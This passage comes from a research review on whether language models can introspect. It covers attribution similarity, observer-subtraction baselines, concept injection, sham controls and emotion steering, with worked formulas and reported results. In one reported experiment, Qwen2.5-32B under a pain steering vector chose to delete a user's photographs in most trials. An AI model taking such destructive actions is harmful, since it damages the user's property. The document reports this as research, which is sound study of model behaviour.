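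The evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. These changes would have broken a code based on unusual phrasing, but might not have broken one that consistently swapped meanings. Denamganaï tested for this by exchanging the reconstructors of Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's descriptions worked equally well with either reconstructor, while Gemma's worked somewhat better with its own. One of the two systems therefore had private conventions, but these didn't explain why both were poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

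### Comparing the causes of a decision and a report

All the scores so far depend on the content of a description. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* instead compares the parts of a model that drive a decision with the parts that drive the report about it. This comparison could be made even if the report were in a language nobody understands.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had preferences about five attributes, such as the price and noise of a washing machine, and the model learned these preferences only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, the model had to state how much weight it gave to each attribute.

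Early in training, the model's choices already matched the hidden preferences well (r = 0.82), but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights inferred from its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included self-reports.

The researchers then added small adapters, which are extra sets of weights, to the early and late versions. Each adapter learned the preferences of one new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that all chose well, but only the models built on the late version reported accurately. For each part of an adapter, the researchers estimated its contribution to the decision and to the report by gradually switching the adapter on and tracing the change in the output. Attribution similarity is the cosine between the two lists of contributions:

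$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(c^{\text{decision}},\,c^{\text{report}}\big)$$

For example, if three parts contribute 4, 1 and 0 to a decision and 3, 2 and 0 to the report, the similarity is 0.94. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the report, it is 0.06.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate self-reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate models, the contributions to both the report and the decision peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate models, the contributions to the report also peaked at layer 38, but those to the decision peaked at layer 49.

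An intervention supported this result. The researchers kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. All the accurate models in this comparison were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so other differences between the versions could have contributed to the gap.

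A low score doesn't show that a report is wrong. The paper suggests that an accurate model with low similarity may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its decisions. High similarity may not be sufficient evidence of accuracy, as the paper treats it, because a model could in principle use the same parts to choose and to report, yet still state its preferences in reverse. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

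The method also needs a decision to compare with the report. To score the report "I feel uneasy", a researcher would first have to find a choice that unease should influence, such as whether to continue a conversation.

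## What an outsider could have said

Suppose a model discusses a sick dog with a user, then rates its own unease at 7 out of 10, and an unease probe also gives a high reading. The two agree, but anyone who had read the conversation could have predicted both. The prompt and the model's visible answer often reveal what the activations contain, just as they do for reports of focus. A high coherence score is evidence of self-access only if an outsider with the same text would have scored lower.

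### Subtracting the observer's score

To correct for this, a researcher can ask an observer to guess the internal reading from the text alone, and then subtract the observer's score from the model's:

$$\text{corrected score} = s(r_{\text{model}}, f) - s(r_{\text{observer}}, f)$$

Here *f* is the internal reference, *s* the coherence score, $r_{\text{model}}$ the self-report and $r_{\text{observer}}$ the observer's guess. If there are several observers, the researcher subtracts the best observer's score. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "premium gap".

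In the following invented example, a model rates its unease after five conversations, and an observer who has only read them guesses how uneasy the model was:

| Conversation | Unease probe | Model's rating | Observer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sofa | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Planning a picnic | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A missing witness | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An unpaid bill | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A sick dog | 5 | 4 | 3 |

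The model's ratings and the observer's both correlate with the probe at 0.6, so the corrected score is 0. The model and the observer also make the same largest error, which is to give the missing witness the highest rating.

Subtracting the observer's score from the model's can miss private information if the model and the observer are right about different conversations. A partial correlation, which holds the observer's ratings constant, shows whether the model's ratings add anything. In the table, the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.8, and the partial correlation between the model's ratings and the probe is 0.25, which is not meaningful with only five conversations. If the two sets had correlated at only 0.3, the partial correlation would have been 0.55, and the model's ratings would have contained information that the observer's lacked, despite the identical scores.

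### Choosing an observer

Each kind of observer removes a different rival explanation, provided the model still scores higher:

| Observer | Rival explanation it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the input | Particular words or topics give the answer away | It may understand too little of the text |
| Another model | Any capable reader could infer the answer | It may be more or less capable than the model |
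| A near-identical model | The advantage comes from similar training | Its internal state may be almost the same |
| The same model, reading its transcript in the third person | The advantage comes from skill or from familiarity with its own style | Rereading can recreate much of the original state |

The last weakness is serious. Unless someone steers the model, an outsider with a copy of it and the same text could compute all its activations, so strictly speaking, almost nothing inside the model would be private. Song and colleagues therefore compare the model only with outsiders who use no more computation than it does.

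Their temperature experiment used two of these observers. A model judged the temperature either immediately after writing a sentence or in a separate prompt that attributed the sentence to an unnamed language model. Other models judged the same sentences. None of these judgments was more accurate than guessing, although the researchers had kept only sentences from clearly low or clearly high settings. Since the self-reports failed too, the experiment doesn't show that an observer can match a successful self-report.

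Differences in ability can also distort the comparison. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. A weak observer would instead make the model's self-knowledge look better than it is. It therefore helps to test each pair of models in both directions.

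### Models predicting their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did this in *Looking Inward*, an early and influential experiment that tested predictions of behaviour rather than of activations. For example, they showed a model the beginning of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be, without letting it write out any reasoning. They then gave it the same beginning without the question and checked what it wrote.

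The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, fine-tuned a second model on the same number of facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Subtracting the other model's accuracy gives corrected scores of 16.7 and 12.8 percentage points. Because both are positive, a difference in general ability can't explain them. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

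Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, so it wasn't simply reciting facts from the earlier training.

The ability was narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself in 74.5% of these cases, and GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5%.

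Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out the answer internally and then extracting its second character. This would explain the failures with long outputs, which a model can't work out in a single step. It would also be a limited kind of privileged access. A model that can work out its next word doesn't necessarily have any information about the state that produces that word, and the same method wouldn't help it report unease.

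Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage without fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its answer, somewhere between the first and the tenth.
- It predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
- It identifies which of five similar questions led to one of its answers.
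- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Ten models took part, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, they predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them (p = 0.021).

This is encouraging, but the observers were fairly easy to beat. The researchers compared each model with the average of its peers, not with the best one. In the overall results, self-prediction averaged 64.2%, while five of the ten models had averages between 65.0% and 66.9%, so self-prediction might have no advantage over the best observer. Also, no observer was nearly identical to the model itself. A fresh copy may do well with a model's clues because both associate the same words with each other, and a sister model with similar training might do just as well.

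### Judgments about language

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) did include near-identical observers. Some of its 21 open models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting values. In one experiment, the models judged pairs of sentences where only one was grammatical. The internal reference was the difference between the log probabilities a model gave the two sentences. The self-report was its answer to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

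For each pair of models A and B, the researchers correlated A's answers with B's probabilities. They dropped the sentence pairs on which almost all models agreed, leaving 294. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should correlate more strongly with them than with another model's.

The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. It was on average only 0.03 lower with an unrelated model's probabilities, and not significantly lower with those of a near-identical model. The models were good at telling which sentence was grammatical, so they had understood the questions.

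The main analysis also controlled for how similar the two models were. In simplified form, it estimated

$$\text{corr}(\text{answers}_A, \text{probabilities}_B) = a + b\cdot\text{similarity}(A,B) + c\cdot[A=B]$$

The last term is *c* when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu would have counted a positive *c* as introspection, and they didn't find one. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree.

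However, controlling for similarity can remove real self-access. Suppose A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.5, and A's probabilities correlate with B's at 0.8. If A's errors are random, its answers will correlate with B's probabilities at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A's advantage of 0.1 comes entirely from reading its own probabilities, but the regression would attribute all of it to similarity and give *c* = 0.

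A *c* of 0 would therefore have been ambiguous, but answers matched the probabilities of unrelated models better than the similarity between the models predicted. We would expect this if the answers came mostly from knowledge of English that all the models share. The experiment is good evidence that such judgments depend little on self-access, though with correlations this low it could have missed a weak dependence.

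Song, Mahowald and Hu think Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they fine-tuned their models and didn't control for similarity between models. The tasks also differ. A model can simulate its next word by generating it as usual, but a question about grammar doesn't make it compute the probabilities of the two sentences being compared.

### Can models learn to report a direction in their activations?

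Ji-An and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked about activations directly. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to influence it. The reporting task had four steps:

1. A model processes short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour.
2. For each sentence, the researchers average the activations over its tokens and take the dot product with a chosen direction. The sentence gets the label 1 if the result is above the median and 0 if it is below.
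3. The prompt shows the model up to several hundred sentences with their labels and describes each label as a score of "the activation of your brain".
4. The model has to give the label for a new sentence.

One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the morality direction, and higher for early principal components than for late ones. A classifier given the activations did much better than the model for every direction. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activations.

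That classifier gave the experiment an upper limit, but the experiment had no observer that saw only the text. If the labelled examples show 1 after sentences about helping strangers and 0 after sentences about stealing, a reader can label the next sentence without seeing the activations.

Singh and colleagues added two controls, one for each kind of direction. For the morality direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels at random before training the probe, so the labels no longer depended on what the sentences meant. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, and a model with access to its activations could in principle report where they fell along that direction. But the models' accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly what they would get by always choosing the more common label. Results were similar for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and for a version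 of Qwen2.5-7B that could take in more examples.

For the principal components, they averaged each sentence's token vectors, taken before the first layer, and trained a simple classifier on the averages. These averages contain little more than which words occur. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the language model did, so the corrected score was zero or negative.

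Singh and colleagues then turned to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicting beliefs. Each prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by stating that Fiat makes Infiniti cars. The researchers measure how strongly the true answer (Nissan) and the false one (Fiat) are present in the activations, and sort each measurement into one of three classes. The model has to predict the class after seeing 30 examples.

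Singh and colleagues gave classifiers only the initial vectors for two names, such as Infiniti and Fiat, without the rest of the prompt, so the classifiers had no sign of a conflict. They were right in 48% to 57% of cases, compared with 42% to 54% for the language models, and did at least as well as the models in every comparison. The classifiers may have relied on how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things better and are less likely to abandon them when a prompt contradicts them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples rather than 30. It shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the names, but not that an observer with equal training would have matched the models.

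Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also altered the activations while leaving the text unchanged, and the models' reports shifted. Singh and colleagues reply that a model might calculate its answer from the names, in which case changing the internal representation of a name would also change the answer. They raise a related objection to experiments in which models must detect such alterations.

The criticism shows that these tasks don't demonstrate privileged access, but not that models lack it. The shuffled labels in particular are a very hard test, because a direction fitted to random labels may correspond to nothing the model normally uses. People can often report their mood, but nobody could report the activity of an arbitrary combination of neurons. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better version of the task might still require privileged access.

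### Hiding the answer from the observer

A better test would use a state that is meaningful to the model but absent from the text. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tried this in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, with a task that required the model to control a state rather than report it. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. Each time, a probe for a property such as positive sentiment gave it a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximize. Since the sentence never changed, an outsider couldn't tell which property was being scored.

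Aoki and colleagues compared runs that rewarded a high probe reading with runs that rewarded a low one. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the final probe readings or the model's own description of the sentence differed significantly in the right direction. But all the effects were small, and most of them came from one dataset and one of the four models. The average reading for sentiment also rose when the scores were random. They note that failing this task doesn't prove that models lack the ability, since the models might be bad at learning from a score.

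Choosing preferences at random also keeps observers from guessing them. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Like Qwen3-32B in the washing-machine experiment, two versions of GPT-4o learned the preferences of fictional people only from examples of choices. Plunkett's team drew the weights behind those choices at random, so observers couldn't use common sense to guess them. The models' reports of the weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their own choices. Reports from models without this training correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so most of the score remains after the correction.

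An observer who watched the trained models make enough choices could work out the weights too. The models may also have stored a fact about their preferences during training instead of observing a decision as they made it.

### When an outsider baseline is too strict

An outside observer can predict a model's behavior well enough to hide the model's real access to itself. To test whether a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer a question correctly, Ashuach and colleagues trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on different models' activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the probe trained on the model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

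This may be because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three main models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects when Gemma will fail can predict fairly well when Llama will. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics.

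Selecting these questions puts the observer at a disadvantage, because what it has learned about its own model's success now misleads it. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The advantage is also only in what a probe can detect, and the models might not be able to put it into words.

A report can be true even if someone else could have made it. A person who says "I'm cold" while visibly shivering is right, and probably says so because they feel cold, even though anyone in the room could have reported it. Likewise, a model's report of unease after a distressing conversation can be accurate even if the corrected score is zero. The report would also count as introspection in Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight sense if the reported state caused it. The corrected score can't show whether it did, because the model could have used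 its internal state, the visible text or both.

A user deciding whether to believe a model's report needs the uncorrected score and the score for guessing. The corrected score is more useful to a safety team deciding whether to question a model or have another system read its transcripts. If the corrected score is zero, the team gains nothing on average by questioning the model instead, even if every answer is true.

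## Changing the internal state and seeing whether the report follows

If researchers change a model's activations but leave the text alone, even a well-informed outsider can't learn about the change by reading the prompt. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the change. This experiment also tests grounding directly.

When researchers add a vector to a model's activations, they know only part of the correct answer to score its report against. They know which vector they added, at which layer and to which tokens, but what the vector represents in the model is still an interpretation.

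### Concept injection

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models with concept injection, which works as follows:

1. The researcher computes a vector for a concept such as "bread" in nearly the same way as Rubin and colleagues, using the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread".
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials.
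3. The researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the model's answer.
4. The model says whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Another Claude model grades the answer. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection before mentioning the concept, and then names the right one.

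With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. These rates are for the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so a typical setting would give lower ones. The standard Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 control trials, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The rate of false alarms depended on how Anthropic had trained the model. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave so many false alarms that none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted them.

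A model steered toward bread might say it detects an injected concept only because a yes lets it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could name any concept even if it detected no injection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. But when he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

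A model that correctly detects an injected vector may still make up other details in its report. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and called it "overly intense". Lindsey's experiment lets us check the detection and the topic, but not the claim about intensity.

### Why always saying yes scores at chance

A score for detection has to combine two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of altered runs on which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sham runs on which it does so. Psychologists who study perception combine them into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

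$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The full formula for AUROC, in which *g* is a score such as the model's rating of how likely a change is, also allows for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}})$$

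If the model only answers yes or no, this simplifies to ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2. Three invented models show how the measures behave:

| Model | Yes on altered runs | Yes on sham runs | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 0.595 |
| Talkative | 60% | 41% | 0.48 | 0.595 |
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

The last model reports a change in every altered run, but it gives the same answer for every sham run. Each comparison between an altered and a sham run is therefore a tie worth half a point, so the AUROC is 0.5. Because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, researchers move rates of 0% and 100% slightly inwards before calculating d′. The model's hit and false-alarm rates are both 100% and move by the same amount, so d′ is 0.

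The cautious model has three times the talkative model's d′ because d′ gives a lot of weight to rare false alarms. This weighting also makes d′ unstable in small samples. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI), Gemma 2 9B had a d′ of 0.53 over 88 pairs of runs, but its AUROC was only 0.511.

### OWMI and its three controls

OWMI covers eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each run starts from an ordinary test question, such as a school maths problem. Ferrara alters one part of the model's processing, for instance by scaling or zeroing the activations at one layer, and asks the model whether anything changed. The answers have to beat three controls:

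- Sham runs ensure that a habit of saying yes or no earns no credit.
- Impact-matched random changes use a random direction, scaled until it disturbs the model's next-token probabilities as much as the targeted change. Matching only the vector's length would usually make the random change too mild.
- A text-only observer, an unaltered copy of the model, sees the visible text and answers the same questions.

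Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model's yes-or-no reports distinguished altered from sham runs to any useful degree. The largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, gave an AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara calculated that the data were compatible with an advantage over chance of at most 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. In a smaller experiment, Mistral 7B reported a change on 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, always answered "no".

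The activations did contain the information. A probe distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. A few layers later, probes made no errors on the 48 test activations. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes. Tested with directions it had not seen in training, it was right on all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs (AUROC about 1.0), so the method can register a report when a model gives one. But the trained copy may have had an easier task, because Ferrara completely replaced its activations at the first three tokens.

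Qwen2.5-7B's answers did not distinguish altered runs from sham runs, but its confidence did, averaging 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on sham runs. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.647, the best among eight models. Luck may have raised that figure somewhat, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.57, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Some models reacted to the random changes. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of runs with a random change, 7% with the targeted change and about 5% of sham runs. Its reports therefore seem to have distinguished some changes from no change. The AUROC of 0.5007 applies to the targeted changes, so it doesn't show that the models are insensitive to all changes.

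Some of the controls were also weaker than planned. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a random change that disturbed the output as much as the targeted one. Mistral 7B's random change disturbed it about 40% more, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the length of the change. He also used the weakest of the three observers he had planned. Models gave more unreadable answers on altered runs, and counting these as no evidence of a change moved the pooled d′ from 0.004 to −0.122.

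Finally, OWMI has not yet scored free-text reconstructions, in which a model describes what the change removed. Zeroing an activation removes no labelled concept, so there is no right answer to compare the description with. This also makes OWMI's result hard to compare with Lindsey's. Scaling an activation doesn't introduce an idea such as bread, and Lindsey's random vectors rarely worked either. They had to be much stronger than his concept vectors, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

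### Leakage and access

A "bread" vector could produce the report "the injected thought is about bread" just by making the word "bread" more likely, as in Lindsey's example of the word "love". OWMI calls this first-order leakage. Second-order access would mean that one part of the model reads the state of another part and the report represents the result.

To estimate the share of leakage, Ferrara proposes comparing the average detection margin $\bar m$, which is *H* − *F* over all strengths, with the margin $m_0$ that remains as the change becomes too weak to affect the output:

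$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{m_0}{\bar m}$$

If the average margin were 0.20 and 0.15 remained, the leakage share λ would be 25%. Ferrara didn't calculate λ for his models, partly because their average margin was only 0.0014, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives a meaningless result.

A larger version of Lindsey's experiment suggests that leakage explains much of how models name an injected concept, but not how they detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither falsely claimed a detection in its 30 or 50 control runs. But even at the best layer, they named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8%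 were "apple".

When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially with injections at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. In another test, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the concept word. This raised correct naming more than detection, by up to 17.7 points in Qwen compared with 11.4.

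Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Lindsey's 20% figure counts only trials in which the model both detects the injection and names the concept, so it is better to score the two separately. In a report of "an injected thought about bread", the claim that a thought was injected could be grounded while the mention of bread is leakage.

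The detections weren't entirely convincing either. At one of the best settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

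### Strange prompts and weakened certainty

A model that detects a change without identifying its content might not be inspecting its activations at all. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same runs. To separate the two, they added a condition in which they leave the activations alone but use the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it.

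Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had distinguished injections from normal runs better than chance, but they often classified these strange prompts as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama still favoured "injection" and Qwen favoured "no intervention". A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain why the models beat chance earlier.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that noticing an internal anomaly is a form of introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. But a model that reports altered activations after reading a strange prompt is wrong about the cause, even if its state was unusual. A useful false-alarm rate should therefore cover strange prompts as well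 as ordinary sham runs.

The online essay *Introspection or entropy?* suggests an even simpler cause. Injection may make a model less certain of any answer, which would move a confident "no" towards "yes" whatever the question. The essay tests this on 14 open models by measuring each model's logit (raw score) for "yes" minus its logit for "no". Ignoring all other answers, a shift in this difference from −8 to −6 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.25%, while a shift of the same size from −1 to 1 raises it from 27% to 73%. A control question such as "Is the Earth flat?" can therefore seem unaffected even when its logit difference has moved as much as that of the detection question.

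On average, injection moved answers to the detection question towards "yes" by only 0.013 more than answers to the factual questions (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). This difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. In a second test, models were asked about "oceans" after injection of either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". No model was significantly more inclined to say yes when the concepts matched.

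The mismatch test supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection depends little on content. The evidence that injection weakens certainty is more mixed. If injection makes every answer less certain, it should push obvious "yes" answers towards "no", which happened in only some models. One of the researchers behind the next experiment objected in the comments that steering had stayed on while the models answered, which adds noise and allows leakage.

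### Removing the vector before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an initial message and a fixed reply. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The injection could affect the answer only through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens, which later tokens attend to.

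At first, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice by reading sampled answers. After the researchers added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

The researchers also looked for the answer inside the model with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Training that discourages a model from claiming unusual abilities might explain the drop, but they didn't test this.

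To find out whether the signal included content, they asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. They scored the choices with mutual information, which measures how much the choice *y* reveals about the injected concept *x*:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The best of 24 prompts scored 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9), which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely concepts. The model nearly always identified "programming" and never "cats" or "bread". A tendency to say the concept word can't explain this result, because the vector was no longer active when the model answered and the answer was a digit whose meaning changed with each shuffle.

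But the 1.66 bits come from layer 62, not from the final output. An injected concept could also linger in the stored keys and values and make one list item stand out without the model recognising it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their controls also don't fully rule out that injection makes the model less certain of its answers. Its answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than its answer to the question about injection.

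The choice of prompt can also reverse the result. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the prompt included the document that helped Qwen. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Reporting where the change happened

Asking the model where a vector was added makes leakage and a bias towards "yes" less plausible explanations for a correct answer. The position task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* uses ten labelled tokens, and a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the label "6". The task needs no judge because it takes the answer from the model's scores for its first output token.

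The study then traces how the answer forms. It identifies 32 "gate heads" in each model's middle layers, which affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer, which help select the position. Restoring the gate heads' outputs to their values from an unaltered run suppressed position reports, even when the router heads still had outputs from an altered run. In another test, the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at a different one:

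| Model | Correct position after injection | Correct "none" without injection | Answer matches the router heads' position | Answer matches the gate heads' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. With random vectors of the same length, the models were right less often than that, so the size of a disturbance can't explain their success. Concepts that the models located more accurately caused only slightly larger changes in the gate heads' inputs, but these changes were better aligned with what the heads read.

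These results are good evidence that an internal change can cause a report, but the researchers had selected concepts that worked well. Accuracy also depended on the labels. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of unaltered runs.

A location may also be unusually easy to report. Rubin and colleagues trained their probe on OLMo 3 32B while the model's weights were still random. The probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. The architecture alone spreads a trace of the location, and the model learns in training to put that trace into its answer. It could learn this without gaining access to the rest of its processing.

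### Injected pain

The most detailed intervention on emotions is in Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). Earlier work had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they answered neutral questions. He then asked the models what had changed and gave them five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. He also tested versions of the Qwen models with an adapter that removes their trained tendency to deny feelings.

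The pain direction affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

A probe could still distinguish pain from sadness in the model's internal state with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model began its report. After training, four of the five model versions named injected emotions correctly on every held-out task, although the text was the same in every condition.

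Without this training, the models almost never named pain. Qwen2.5-32B never did in 2,880 steered trials. In the two smaller models, Ferrara compared reports made with the state present to reports based only on the text the model had written under steering. For pain, sadness and fear together, the presence of the state raised accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 conditions.

In these tests, steering was not applied while the model read the question or wrote its report, so Ferrara repeated them with steering left on throughout. At roughly the strength used in the earlier work, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the steering had biased its judgements in general. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain more often in self-reports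 than in this control, by 2.2 percentage points.

Results were better for sadness and fear, which exceeded the control in 6 of 20 comparisons. For example, at the higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B named injected fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of judgements about the neutral passage.

An unsteered model was often better at recognising pain when it read the answers written under strong steering. It identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on which model had written them.

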